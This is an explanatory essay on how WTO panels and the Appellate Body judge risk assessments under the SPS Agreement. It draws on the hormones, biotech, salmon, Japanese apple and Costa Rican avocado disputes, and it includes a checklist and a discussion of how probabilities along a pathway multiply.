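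The panel had compared its experts' answers and followed either the majority or the view that seemed best supported. According to the Appellate Body, the panel should have decided only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" supported the risk assessment, not whether the assessment was correct.

The Appellate Body then explained that a panel should start with the government's own assessment, identify the science behind the measure, and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science may be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate by the standards of the field. The panel then considers whether the government's conclusions follow from the evidence it cites, and whether the assessment's results are enough to warrant the measure. The panel may ask its experts for help with any of these steps, but it may not ask whether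 they would have reached the same conclusion.

This standard is more generous than the treatment of Dr Lucier's estimate in 1998, since a minority view no longer has to overturn the majority view. But a respected scientist's alarm satisfies only the requirement that the view come from a respected source. The government still needs research that meets the standards of the field and an argument connecting that research to its conclusion.

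In practice, a panel will find it hard to check the reasoning without also judging the science. Whether skin damage in mice supports a conclusion about people who eat beef is itself a scientific question, and the experts were divided on it. Dr Guttenplan thought Europe had been thorough in identifying potential harms but called the evidence that they would occur "weak". At the hearing he, Dr Boobis and a third expert, Dr Boisseau, agreed that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body considered this beside the point, because the panel's task was to review Europe's assessment. This approach is consistent with the rule that there is no minimum size of risk, but it means a ban could survive even if the scientist most sympathetic to it thought the danger too small to calculate.

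The ruling also strengthened what the Appellate Body had said in 1998 about misuse. This time Europe had evidence from its committee, which had examined misplaced implants, black-market drugs and incorrect doses, and reported in 2002 that they could leave meat with two to several hundred times as much oestradiol as untreated meat. The panel did not address this evidence because Europe had not first shown specifically that residues could cause harm. The Appellate Body found this reasoning wrong, because the amount of hormone that people eat affects whether it can harm them, and the experts who were reassuring had assumed good veterinary practice. The United States and Canada replied that farmers have no economic reason to exceed the prescribed dose. The Appellate Body said the panel could have examined that argument but had not.

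Europe did not have to express the risk in numbers, although the Appellate Body found it hard to understand a risk "devoid of any indication of potentiality". It was enough to show that the residues in beef could contribute to the harm, without separating their effect from that of oestrogens from other sources. This matters for diseases with many causes, because a government would otherwise have to prove an effect that no experiment could isolate.

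The Appellate Body did not decide whether the second ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel had relied on Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, who had both taken part in the JECFA evaluations that Europe was disputing. The United States and Europe settled in 2009 on a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle, so no tribunal applied the new approach to Europe's evidence.

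### What makes a risk ascertainable

Neither ruling defines "ascertainable". The 2008 ruling excludes the strictest reading, which would require direct evidence of harm, such as patients made ill by treated beef. Europe had to show that harm could arise from the residues, not that it would. The Appellate Body also said that it would be unethical to require tests on people for a substance that may be toxic, and it saw no objection to extrapolating from animal experiments.

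On a literal reading, a risk is ascertainable if somebody could find out whether it exists. Europe would then have needed only to identify a question that scientists could investigate. Some of the Appellate Body's language supports this reading. For example, it agreed with Canada that examining the potential for harm means asking whether the harm "could ever occur".

But the Appellate Body also said that an assessment may conclude that there is no ascertainable risk, in which case the government may not take a measure. So a risk must be more than open to investigation to be ascertainable. Otherwise, every risk the assessors investigated would be ascertainable, and they could never reach that conclusion.

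The rulings best fit a reading between these two. A government needs evidence that a particular agent can cause a particular harm under the conditions in which people will encounter it. The usual way to provide this evidence is to test a mechanism. For oestradiol, that means showing that the hormone remains in the meat, that the body absorbs it and that it can damage cells at roughly the resulting dose.

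A government can probably show that a risk exists without a tested mechanism. The Appellate Body observed in Japan–Apples that "risk of cancer" means nothing by itself, whereas the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes is a particular risk. Researchers had strong statistical evidence about smoking before they understood how smoke causes tumours, and a panel would be very unlikely to reject such evidence because the mechanism was unknown. It is unclear how well a government must test a mechanism when it has no such statistics, because the Appellate Body never decided whether Europe's laboratory evidence was enough.

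### When there is too little evidence to assess

A government that cannot yet complete a risk assessment may be able to rely on Article 5.7. It must show that the relevant evidence is insufficient, base a provisional measure on the pertinent information available, seek more information, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate quantitative or qualitative assessment.

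Gruszczynski explains that this is different from uncertainty. If there are many studies but they conflict, assessors have to do the assessment and describe the conflict. The Appellate Body also held in the salmon case that unknown elements do not excuse a government from assessing the risk.

EC–Biotech (2006) shows how hard it can be to use Article 5.7. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops. According to a WTO news item (2006), the panel found that Europe had operated an undeclared general moratorium on new approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. Six member states (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had also banned products that Europe's own scientific committees had found safe. The six states said those findings were unconvincing and needed further study, and Europe defended the bans under Article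 5.7.

The national governments' documents named possible harms, such as insects becoming resistant to the toxin in a modified maize or bacteria acquiring a gene for antibiotic resistance. The panel held that there was enough evidence to assess the products, so Article 5.7 did not apply. It also held that none of the six governments had based its ban on a risk assessment as the treaty defines one, according to a summary from InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties. The documents named harms and called for more research, but they did not evaluate those harms. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, noted that the panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe was too cautious.

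Vecchione, in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* (2012), sees a paradox in this approach. A government that relies on Article 5.7 has to prove that the science is inadequate, but tribunals treat a completed risk assessment as proof that the science is adequate. Once one committee has finished an assessment, a government that distrusts the result will find it hard to argue that no assessment is possible. Vecchione found that no government had yet won a WTO dispute by invoking the precautionary principle. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (2008) similarly criticizes the biotech ruling for taking a deterministic view of risk, which it says suits new technologies badly because there is so little background knowledge about them.

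The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Europe argued in both the hormones and the biotech disputes that this had become a general rule of international law. The Appellate Body and the biotech panel both declined to decide whether it had, according to the WTO panel's report.

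The Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle is reflected in Article 5.7 and in each government's right to choose a high level of protection. It added that panels should remember that responsible governments are often cautious when a harm may be irreversible. The principle may affect how governments and tribunals treat the evidence, but it cannot replace evidence or release a government from Article 5.1.

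In the 2008 hormones ruling, the Appellate Body made Article 5.7 somewhat easier to use. The panel had held that where assessments already existed, a government needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that undermined the basis of earlier knowledge. The Appellate Body rejected this as too rigid and held that new evidence from a qualified and respected source can be enough if it calls into question scientists' conclusions from older research. Under this standard, the six governments in the biotech case would still have needed such evidence, because remaining unconvinced would not have been enough.

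### Zero risk and unverified risks

Gruszczynski argues that the right to accept no risk at all loses much of its value if a government may act only on ascertainable risks. Some dangers that are hypothetical today will turn out to be real. A country with a zero-risk policy would want to guard against those too, but the rule prevents this until someone verifies them. He thinks Article 5.7 only partly solves the problem, because it applies where data are lacking, not where scientists have plenty of data and still cannot settle the question.

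The Appellate Body treats whether a risk exists and how much risk to accept as separate questions. In 2008 it explained that a government's chosen level of protection cannot determine the result of its risk assessment in advance, because the assessment would then serve no purpose. The right to choose zero risk allows a government to refuse any risk, however small, that an assessment finds.

This answer is good when a measure rests only on theoretical uncertainty. Every product carries some uncertainty of that kind, so a government that could act on it could ban anything. Article 5.1 would then require nothing of a country that announced a zero-risk policy, and Mexico could have defended its corn decree simply by citing such a policy.

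The answer is weaker where there is only a little evidence of a danger. Science alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough to say that a risk exists. Assessors who insist on strong evidence will miss some real dangers, while those who accept weak evidence will find risks in some harmless products. A government that wants no risk has good reason to prefer the second mistake, so its tolerance for risk affects what it should count as a risk.

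The dispute over oestradiol is an example. If Dr Cogliano was right, the data could not show whether there was a safe threshold. Europe assumed there was none, which was partly a scientific judgment and partly a choice about which mistake would be worse. That assumption largely determined whether tiny residues counted as a risk.

The Appellate Body partly recognized this in 2008, when it said that an assessment cannot be "entirely isolated" from the level of protection. That level may affect what research a government does and how, but not how rigorous or objective the research is. Combined with the rule on minority views, this lets a cautious government commission studies that others thought unnecessary, adopt a cautious assumption that respectable scientists share, and ban a product even if the resulting risk is very small, although Japan–Apples raised doubts about whether such a ban would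 be proportionate.

Gruszczynski's objection still applies to real dangers for which nobody yet has respectable evidence. The treaty leaves countries exposed to these dangers until the evidence appears, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible. But without that evidence, a government would struggle to explain why it was guarding against this danger and not the many others that nobody has ruled out.

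## Moving from possibility to likelihood: Australia's salmon reports

A quarantine assessment must evaluate how likely a disease is to arrive and do harm, as well as whether it could. Australian officials mostly failed to evaluate that likelihood for Canadian salmon in 1996 and largely succeeded in 1999. The fish and the diseases were much the same both times, so comparing the two assessments shows fairly clearly what evaluating likelihood involves.

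### The ban and the reports behind it

Australia did not restrict salmon products until 1975, when it prohibited imports of dead salmon and trout unless they had been treated in a way that the Director of Quarantine thought likely to keep disease out. In practice, importers could sell canned and heat-treated salmon but not fresh, chilled or frozen fish. The diseases do not harm people. At first the ban mainly protected trout that Australians fished for sport, since commercial salmon farming began there only in 1986. By 1994–95 the ban also shielded salmon farms from Canadian competition. The farms, most of them in Tasmania, were producing about 6,200 tons a year, according to the WTO panel's report.

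After talks with Canada in 1994, Australia agreed to put its risk analysis in writing. As agreed with Canada and the United States, it started with wild, ocean-caught adult Pacific salmon, which made up 58% of Canada's uncooked salmon exports.

In a May 1995 draft, the Australian Quarantine and Inspection Service listed the events that would all have to happen before a foreign disease could establish itself in Australia. It also noted that there was no evidence of disease spreading through fish sold as human food, despite a large trade within and between continents. It concluded that the risk was negligible and recommended admitting headless, gutted fish on conditions that included inspection and certification.

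The service then consulted the public. A revised draft of May 1996 listed options but made no recommendation. In the final report of December 1996, officials examined 24 disease agents and wrote that up to 20 agents foreign to Australia might be present in the fish. They said the probability of a disease establishing itself was low. But they warned that an outbreak could threaten the survival of fish farms and recreational fisheries, and that Australia would almost certainly never get rid of the disease. They recommended keeping the ban, and the Director of Quarantine agreed on 13 December.

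### The experts' criticisms

The panel asked its scientific advisers whether any advance in knowledge between May 1995 and December 1996 could justify the opposite conclusion. David Burmaster, an American risk consultant, did not think so.

Marion Wooldridge, a risk specialist at Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory, made the most useful criticism. She considered the 1995 draft a clear and competent qualitative assessment. She objected that in the final report, officials first argued that they lacked the data for a numerical estimate, then proceeded as if they could therefore discuss only whether a disease might enter. They wrote that their paper covered possible routes into the water but did "not calculate the likelihood that exposure will occur". Wooldridge considered this the most important difference between the two reports. Someone who cannot tell whether a risk is one in ten thousand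 or one in a million may still have good grounds for calling it very low, as officials had in the draft.

Wooldridge also had trouble finding out why the conclusion had changed. People who comment on a draft may correct its facts or tell the government how much risk they will accept, but only corrections of fact should change the estimate of the risk. She could not separate the two kinds of comment in the final report, and she could not find some of the draft's data there, including tables on municipal waste water.

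Burmaster applied a stricter standard, and both reports failed it. He thought a dispute like this called for numerical probabilities with stated uncertainties, and neither report contained them.

Christopher Rodgers, a fish disease consultant based in Spain, preferred the draft and said he got completely lost in the final report. But he also raised a difficulty for Canada's case. According to the WTO's *Transcript of the Joint Meeting with Experts, Held on 4 February 1998*, he told the panel that the draft, the final report and a numerical assessment Canada had submitted in 1997 reached a similar scientific conclusion, that the risk was low or negligible. In his view, Australia had considered the science and then made a political decision after consulting the public.

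If Rodgers was right, Australia had a better defence than the one it used. A government may decide that a low risk is still too high. Officials could have kept the draft's evaluation and said that Australia would not accept even that low a risk, although they would have had to explain why it accepted similar risks from other fish. Instead, they rewrote the draft and removed much of its evaluation of the risk.

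### What the Appellate Body required

The panel had decided that the measure in dispute was Australia's heat-treatment rule, and that the 1996 report did not support that rule. It therefore did not need to decide whether the report was a proper risk assessment, and assumed that it was. The Appellate Body held that the measure was the ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. It therefore reversed the panel's finding and used the facts the panel had established to decide for itself whether the report met the treaty's definition of a risk assessment.

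The WTO's Appellate Body tested Australia's report against the three requirements in paragraph 121 of its own October 1998 report. A risk assessment must identify the diseases and their consequences, evaluate their likelihood, and evaluate that likelihood again under each measure the government might apply.

Australia met the requirement to identify the diseases. Its officials had named all 24 and described the damage they could do. The panel also required assessors to examine each disease separately rather than give one overall risk for the group, and it found that the officials had done so. Identifying the diseases takes some work, but it is the easiest part of an assessment to satisfy, because an official can name a disease and describe its effects without knowing anything about its chances of arriving.

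### Why "some" evaluation was not enough

The panel noted that the 1996 report contained "some elements of both probability and possibility" and assumed, without deciding, that this was enough to meet the likelihood requirement.

The Appellate Body called this hesitation "unfortunate". It pointed out in paragraph 124 that the treaty refers to "the evaluation of the likelihood" and not to some evaluation of it. This argument is weak on its own, because few treaty drafters would write "some evaluation", and the word "the" doesn't indicate how thorough an evaluation has to be.

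The better argument comes from the panel's own findings, which the Appellate Body relied on in paragraph 129. The panel found that officials gave more weight to unknown and uncertain elements in 1996 than in 1995. It said this sometimes led to "general and vague statements of mere possibility", which did not assess probability in either numbers or words. Having found that, the panel could not sensibly assume that the report contained the evaluation the treaty requires.

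The passages that the panel quoted show the problem. In their conclusions on the disease agents, the officials wrote that "there will be an unknown chance" that imported fish would be infected, and that there was "some degree of uncertainty about the confidence that can be had" in any estimate. Wooldridge remarked that people could work this out before they began a risk assessment. The same would be true of almost any animal product from any country, including products that Australia willingly allowed in.

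Another passage dealt with the chance that food meant for people would end up in contact with animals that could catch a disease from it. The officials thought this chance was probably small but hard to quantify, and wrote that "because of the potential consequences this chance cannot be ignored". They did estimate the likelihood, but then based their conclusion on the severity of the harm. Severe consequences are a good reason to accept less risk, but they do not make an outbreak more likely.

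The officials did better with *Parvicapsula*, a parasite of salmon. They wrote that nobody could completely rule out its becoming established in Australia, but they considered the likelihood "very low" because the parasite needs a second host to complete its life cycle and had not spread from the Pacific coast of North America despite a substantial trade in uncooked salmon from there. A reader can check both reasons and dispute the conclusion. If the officials had treated the other diseases this way, their report might well have met this requirement.

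It is not clear how many of the 24 diseases the report handled badly. The Appellate Body did not go through them all. It observed that the panel had cited passages on only two named diseases, along with a line from the summary and some general conclusions, but the panel had offered these as examples. The finding against Australia therefore rests more on the panel's overall description of the report than on a count of its gaps.

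The ruling also does not settle whether a government must evaluate every disease it names. The panel had suggested that a proper assessment of one disease might be enough if that disease could justify the whole measure. This seems sensible, and nothing in the Appellate Body's reasoning contradicts it. A government should need to evaluate fully only the diseases it relies on, so a country with good evidence that a single virus would probably arrive in frozen fish should not lose its case because it said too little about 23 others.

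### Unknowns and numbers

Australia's officials could point to many real gaps in scientific knowledge. Rodgers agreed that scientists knew little about diseases in wild fish, and James Winton of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, the panel's fourth expert, said there were large gaps in the data needed for a full numerical assessment. The Appellate Body nevertheless held in paragraph 130 that such gaps do not excuse a government from any part of a risk assessment, and it cited the treaty's general duties to rely on scientific evidence.

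Officials may write that they do not know how long a bacterium survives in frozen flesh, but they must still use what they do know to judge how likely an outbreak is. Otherwise, since every assessment contains unknowns, any government could avoid evaluating likelihood by listing them. This would be easiest for the governments that did the least research, because they would have the most unknowns to list.

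The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that assessors may express likelihood in words or in numbers. Of the four experts, only Burmaster insisted on numbers. Canada had argued that Australia must determine the probability of harm, but when the panel questioned it, Canada accepted that a description such as "extremely low" or "negligible" would be enough. The United States, a third party with its own complaint about the salmon ban, also rejected the idea that "likelihood" means a numerical value.

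### Comparing the precautions

The Appellate Body also found that Australia had not properly evaluated likelihood under the different measures it might have applied. For each disease, officials had listed precautions such as testing, freezing, vaccination and limits on where the fish could come from, and had given some indication of how far most of them could reduce the risk. They had done much less to compare the policies the government could choose between.

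The report described five such policies in detail. The strictest was to admit only effectively heat-treated salmon. Others were to admit fillets ready for sale or, as the 1995 draft had recommended, headless and gutted fish. The loosest was to follow the international animal health organization's standard, which required only gutting. The officials identified the strictest option as the safest and the loosest as the riskiest, but did not rank those in between. They wrote that the difference in risk between the options was "incremental and cannot be quantified". The panel found that the officials had identified the options without substantially evaluating how well each would reduce the overall risk. It still assumed that the requirement was met, and the Appellate Body rejected that assumption for the same reason as before.

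Australia had very little basis for saying that the heat-treated salmon it admitted was safer than the salmon it banned. Its existing rules allowed salmon in if a processor had kept it at 35°C for at least seven hours. But for 13 of the 24 diseases, the officials wrote that they knew of no published information on treatments, such as heating or disinfection, that might reduce the risk. A 1995 Australian scientific review had also concluded that fish heated to low temperatures carried essentially the same risks as fresh or frozen fish.

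Because Australia had offered no other assessment, the Appellate Body concluded that the ban on ocean-caught salmon was not based on a risk assessment. Australia had no assessment for other kinds of Canadian salmon, including farmed fish. It had already lost on those and did not appeal. The Appellate Body also upheld a finding that Australia had been arbitrarily strict about salmon. Australia admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for use as bait, although the evidence before the panel suggested that these were at least as risky.

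Canada was less successful with its claim that a milder measure would have been enough. The Appellate Body could not decide the claim because the panel had not established how much protection the alternatives would provide. The result is slightly perverse, because the missing comparison was partly Australia's fault and left Canada without the facts to prove its point.

### The 1999 analysis

Australia had until 6 July 1999 to comply. It published new final risk analyses and the resulting policies on 19 July, according to *Salmon*, the Australian Department of Agriculture's list of official notices. The analyses covered dead salmon and trout products, other marine fish and live ornamental fish. By assessing them together, Australia could answer the complaint that it was strict about salmon but lax about other fish.

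For salmon, the officials now rated the probability that each important disease would establish itself, using ordered terms such as "low" and "very low". They based each rating on separate judgments about whether the disease would arrive in the product and whether susceptible fish would then be exposed to it. They combined the rating with the severity of the consequences, compared the result with the risk Australia was prepared to accept, and considered which precautions would reduce any excessive risk to that level. The analysis was still qualitative and many of the old gaps in the data remained, but the officials no longer treated those gaps as a reason not to reach a judgment.

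Australia lifted the ban and admitted uncooked salmon on conditions that included gutting the fish and removing their heads. Canada objected to the conditions and asked for a compliance panel within days. The WTO circulated that panel's report on 18 February 2000.

The compliance panel accepted that the 1999 analysis was a proper risk assessment. Canada had criticized its methods, but the panel found no flaws serious enough to destroy reasonable confidence in the evaluation, and especially in the levels of risk that officials had assigned. It also rejected Canada's argument that Australia was still arbitrarily stricter about salmon than about other fish.

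Australia nevertheless lost on a rule that salmon could leave quarantine only in "consumer-ready" form. Skinless fillets of any size qualified, but fillets with the skin on had to weigh less than 450 grams, and larger pieces had to go to approved plants for processing. The rule was meant to limit the fish waste that might reach Australian rivers and coasts. The panel found that the risk analysis did not reasonably support the rule and that the rule restricted trade more than necessary. Weighing more than 450 grams does not make a fillet more infectious, so Australia needed to explain what the limit added to the other precautions.

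The panel also ruled against a ban that the state of Tasmania had imposed in October 1999, because no risk assessment supported it. Australia was responsible for Tasmania's ban under WTO law, even though the national government had just decided that such a ban was unnecessary. Some of the new measures took effect after the July deadline, so Australia had remained in breach in the meantime.

The two governments settled in May 2000. A letter to Canada's ambassador, reproduced in *Dispute Settlement* (2000), records an agreed solution on the consumer-ready rule. Australia issued new quarantine requirements the next day.

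Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, takes the compliance ruling as evidence that the SPS Agreement can effectively protect human health. The support is indirect, since the case was about fish diseases. But it should reassure health ministries that Australia could keep several precautions against diseases its own officials thought unlikely to become established. Australia could do this because the officials had evaluated that likelihood and the precautions followed from their evaluation.

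### A checklist for reading a risk assessment

The following questions are based on the rulings and the experts' criticisms. They apply to a report on any danger, although a WTO panel would enforce them only for pests and diseases.

- Have the assessors named each harm and described its consequences?
- Have they stated, in words or numbers, how likely each harm is that the proposed measure depends on?
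- Do they give reasons specific to that harm, or would the same sentence be true of almost anything?
- Where information is missing, have they identified the gap and still made a judgment from the evidence they have?
- Have they estimated how far each realistic precaution would reduce the likelihood, including the precaution they recommend?
- Can a reader tell their estimate of the risk apart from their opinion of how much risk is acceptable?
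- Does each detail of the proposed measure follow from the assessment?

The question about specific reasons is probably the quickest to apply. Anyone who asked it would have faulted the "unknown chance" passage at once, but not the one on *Parvicapsula*, even though the officials admitted uncertainty in both.

### Does the requirement ask for too much?

Critics can object that a regulator facing a new disease cannot know how likely it is to arrive and spread. Suppose a virus has just appeared on foreign fish farms, and nobody knows which species it infects, how much of it a fish must swallow to fall ill, or whether it survives freezing. By the time scientists find out, the virus may be in local rivers permanently. Requiring regulators to evaluate likelihood therefore seems to favour the exporter when caution is most valuable.

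Some of the evidence in the salmon case supports this objection. Rodgers told the panel that the difference between possibility and probability depended largely on whether reliable data existed. Without data, he said, a qualitative analysis could produce only the possible outcome of a series of events. If he was right, a regulator with poor data cannot establish more than possibility. The European Communities, a third party in the case, made a related point. It thought Canada's demand for probability implied a numerical assessment, which would often not be feasible.

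The main reply is that "likelihood" does not require a number, or even much precision. Wooldridge explained that an assessor can call a risk negligible if most relevant experts, given all the available data, would think it highly unlikely that the organism could pass through every necessary stage. She accepted that this judgment is partly subjective and said assessors must therefore show their reasoning. Rodgers himself suggested using a range of expert opinion where data were missing, and said at the hearing that risk assessment should estimate probability "either quantitatively or qualitatively". His position was closer to hers than his written answer suggests.

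Regulators also tend to have more data than they think. In 1994 New Zealand had assessed the same Canadian fish for 23 of the diseases on Australia's list. Its officials judged the risk from 15 of them negligible based only on the chance that they would be in the product when it arrived. They then calculated the risk for furunculosis, a bacterial disease they considered the most likely to be introduced. Wooldridge saw no convincing reason why Australia could not have used the same data, at least for the stages before the fish left Canada. Rodgers was more cautious, because New Zealand had relied partly on expert opinion and Australian waters might differ.

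An assessor can sometimes say how much a precaution would help without knowing the initial risk. If gutting removes nearly all the tissue in which a virus lives, the remaining risk is a small fraction of the original, whatever that was. The international guidelines that Australia had to take into account allowed for cases in which a series of precautions might reduce the risk so much that nobody needed an accurate estimate of the initial risk.

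A regulator also does not have to find that an outbreak is likely. Australia argued before the panel that it had no duty to estimate probability because the hormones ruling had rejected any minimum size of risk. But a government must evaluate the likelihood even though no minimum applies. A country that accepts very little risk may act even if the likelihood is "low" or "very low", and Australian officials' rating of "low" in 1999 did not count against them.

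These replies work well for salmon, which countries had traded for decades. They are weaker for the virus that appeared last month. An honest assessor might be unable to choose between "very low" and "high" without inventing an answer. The government would then have to rely on a provisional measure under Article 5.7. Australia did not invoke that article, and the panel thought a ban more than 20 years old could hardly count as provisional. The likelihood requirement is therefore hardest on a government that wants to keep a restriction indefinitely without finding out more, which seems fair.

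A more persistent problem is that officials who know they must write "low" or "very low" can do so on little evidence. The compliance panel's test of reasonable confidence gives some protection, because a panel can ask why officials chose one rating over another. But a panel can examine only the reasons officials give, and for a new disease a careful guess may rest on the same two or three facts as a careless one.

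## Tracing the pathway from the product to the harm

A rating such as "low" or "high" is easier to check when assessors set out the pathway, the chain of events that must all occur for a hazard to end in harm, because a reader can then question each event separately. The main WTO rulings on pathways come from disputes over fruit. In each dispute the disease was real, and the governments disagreed about whether fruit sold for eating could carry it into the importing country.

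### Fire blight and Japan's apple rules

Fire blight, a bacterial disease of apples, pears and related plants, took about 220 years to spread from New York State to its present range. Japan wanted to keep it out, and from 1994 admitted American apples only from designated orchards in Washington and Oregon, each surrounded by a 500-metre buffer zone. Officials had to inspect the orchard and the zone at least three times a year, and one blighted tree in either disqualified the orchard. Packers also had to disinfect the fruit with chlorine. The United States argued that it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that such apples do not transmit the disease.

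Japan relied on a pest risk analysis from 1999, which graded risks from A (extremely high) to D (extremely low) and gave fire blight an A. But its officials had based that grade on all the ways the bacterium might enter the country, including on nursery plants, cut flowers and pollen. According to the WTO's panel report, only one paragraph in the relevant chapter dealt specifically with fresh fruit. In it, the officials noted that people do not eat all the fruit shops sell, and that some ends up outdoors as waste.

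Evidence from both governments showed that the risk varies greatly by type of plant material. Nursery stock and budding material had spread fire blight in some cases, but the experts knew of no case in which mature apples had introduced it to a new area, so the A grade was very weak evidence about the risk from apples.

Japan replied that a government may organize its assessment by disease or by product. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in November 2003, but held that the assessors must still attribute a likelihood to each possible source of the disease. Japan could have covered every host in one report if it had evaluated apples separately. The Appellate Body did not decide whether a government also needs a separate evaluation for each exporting country.

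One reason for this requirement is practical. Japan's rules applied to apples, so they could remove only the risk that came from apples. Klaus Geider, a plant pathologist who advised the panel, thought the greatest danger came from travellers carrying contaminated plants or fruit into Japan, which inspecting orchards in Oregon would not prevent.

### The chain from orchard to orchard

For an American apple to start an outbreak in Japan, the bacterium must be in or on the fruit at harvest. It must survive storage and shipping, get from the discarded apple to a host plant, infect that plant and spread.

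The evidence for the first step in this chain was weak for mature, healthy-looking apples. Nobody had established that such apples were infected, and they very rarely had bacteria on their surface. But immature apples can be infected, and Japan pointed out that a packer might ship some by mistake. In November 2002, codling moth larvae had been found in apples sent from Washington to Taiwan. The United States objected that Japan had no evidence of failures in American controls against immature fruit. The panel and the Appellate Body still let Japan consider such errors, because plant inspections rarely catch everything.

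Japan also had support for the next link, because the panel accepted that bacteria inside an infected apple could survive handling, storage and transport. Cool, humid storage does reduce the number of bacteria on the surface. The panel rejected the separate theory that contaminated crates could carry the disease, because the bacterium is unlikely to survive on them.

Japan's case failed on whether the bacterium would spread from an apple to a plant. Experiments that imitated discarded apples had produced no visible contamination. The experts said rain and bees can carry the bacterium over short distances, but they were describing spread between flowers, not from fruit. Nobody had shown that birds carried it. The panel found Japan's evidence on this link "essentially circumstantial" or unconvincing to the experts, and concluded that the overall risk from apples was negligible. The severe and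 irreversible damage Japan feared if the bacterium reached its trees was not evidence that apples would carry it there.

The arithmetic of a chain explains why one link mattered so much. If harm requires events A, B and C in that order, its probability is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

None of these factors can exceed one, so their product cannot exceed the smallest of them. If four links in a chain each have a probability of 90% and a fifth has a probability of one in a million, the probability of the whole chain is about 0.66 in a million. Better evidence about the four likely links would hardly change that figure.

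Having no evidence about a link is different from having evidence that it is unlikely. If assessors know nothing about one link, the other four put an upper limit on the probability of harm, but the true probability could be anywhere from zero to that limit. The assessors have then shown only that the harm is possible. In Japan's case, there was also evidence that the transfer was unlikely, including a long history of trade in apples to places that had remained free of fire blight. Even without such evidence, a government could lose a dispute because it had not supported a link, and the ruling would not show that the product was safe.

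The multiplication also applies only within one pathway. A disease that can enter on fruit or on nursery plants has two pathways, and closing one leaves the other open.

Another weakness of the passages on apples in Japan's 1999 analysis was that the officials had not evaluated how likely it was that harvesting would contaminate an apple, that a damaged apple would get into a shipment, or that it would then rot. The passages said that immature apples "can be infected" and that a rotten apple "can be the source of transmission", and at one point used the word "probability". Chris Hale, another of the experts, listed further steps that the officials had overlooked, including survival during transport and transfer to a host.

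Japan had also considered only the precautions it already used, and only in combination. Ian Smith, who headed the European Plant Protection Organization, said the analysis was mainly meant to show that each precaution had some effect. Nobody had asked whether fewer would be enough. The experts suggested one possible rule, that exporters should not ship apples from severely blighted orchards. Tracing the pathway would have helped Japan see which links each precaution acted on and which precautions duplicated each other.

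All the experts called the risk negligible, and Smith acknowledged that this logically implied unrestricted trade, but none of them wanted Japan to remove all its controls at once. The Appellate Body treated their caution as advice about how to change a quarantine system, which is a separate question from how likely an apple is to infect a tree. That is a fair reading, but their hesitation also suggests that they were not completely confident the risk was negligible.

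After winning the case, the United States challenged Japan's revised rules, and a WTO compliance panel found against Japan again in June 2005 (*Japan*, 2005).

### Costa Rica's avocado scores

Costa Rica did much of what Japan had failed to do. It assessed a particular product, disease and route, and rated every step, but its assessment still failed.

In May 2015 Costa Rica stopped avocado imports from nine countries, including Mexico, the world's largest producer (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica bans avocado imports from 9 countries*, 2015). It wanted to keep out the avocado sunblotch viroid. A viroid is a small loop of genetic material, simpler than a virus. The sunblotch viroid infects only avocados, and Costa Rican officials wrote that it can cut the yield of Hass trees by 15–30% even when the trees look healthy. In January 2018 Costa Rica set conditions for imports. An exporting country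 had to certify that the fruit or the place where it grew was free of the viroid, or agree to a joint programme of precautions. Laboratories would also test every shipment on arrival.

The officials worried that someone who had eaten an imported avocado might plant the stone, or throw it away somewhere it could sprout. The seedling might carry the viroid, which could then pass to other trees through grafting, pollen or contaminated tools. The officials said that most Costa Rican growers raised their own planting material instead of buying it from regulated nurseries, and could easily get stones from wholesale markets and food processors.

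To assess this risk, they used a manual to score each factor 3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low or 0 for negligible, then added up the scores. *コスタリカ－生鮮アボカドの輸入に関する措置（DS524）* (So, 2022), a Japanese-language study of the case, gives the results for Mexican avocados.

| Stage | Factors | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Presence in exported fruit; survival in transit; survival of treatment after harvest; escape from detection at the border; transfer to a host tree | 14.63 out of 15 | High |
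| Establishment | Available hosts; suitable environment; growing practices and controls; other traits of the pest | 7 out of 12 | Medium |
| Spread | Suitable environment; natural barriers; movement with goods; intended use of the fruit; carriers; natural enemies | 14 out of 18 | Medium |
| Consequences | Economic; environmental | 4 out of 6 | Medium |
| Total | | 39.63 out of 51 | High |

Mexico brought a complaint, and a panel reported in April 2022. The panel checked whether the science behind the assessment was legitimate, and whether the assessors' reasoning from it was objective and coherent. The Appellate Body, building on the second hormones case, had set out both checks in Australia–Apples (2010), a dispute over apples from New Zealand.

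The panel accepted most of the research that Costa Rica cited as legitimate science, since it came from respected sources such as scientific journals. But the assessment also assumed that Costa Rica was free of the viroid, and the panel found that this claim was not legitimate science. The surveys behind it had concentrated on the main growing areas. Costa Rica could not show that its officials had sampled wild and backyard trees, or that they had retested trees with suspicious results from 2014 and 2015. Mexico failed to prove that the viroid was present, so the question remained open. It mattered a great deal because an infected stone from Mexico would add much less to the danger if the viroid was already in Costa Rica.

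The reasoning was weaker, because the officials had given almost no explanation of how their evidence led to each score. They justified some scores by copying the manual's description, written for pests in general, without adapting it to the viroid. The fixed format also didn't let them account for how fast the viroid multiplies and spreads, which the panel considered central to whether it would establish itself.

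This pathway differed from others because it required stones to be planted and to sprout, and the officials had not estimated, even in words, how often either happened. They had also ignored differences in climate and soil between regions, and so overestimated how readily stones would sprout across the country. The panel concluded that the ratings for entry, establishment and spread were not objectively justifiable.

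It also criticized the officials for ignoring that the probabilities of the conditions for entry and establishment multiply. If the officials had found that the viroid had no chance of getting from an imported avocado to a tree, an outbreak would have been impossible. They would have scored that factor 0, but the total would have fallen only from 39.63 to about 37, which is still nearly three-quarters of the maximum.

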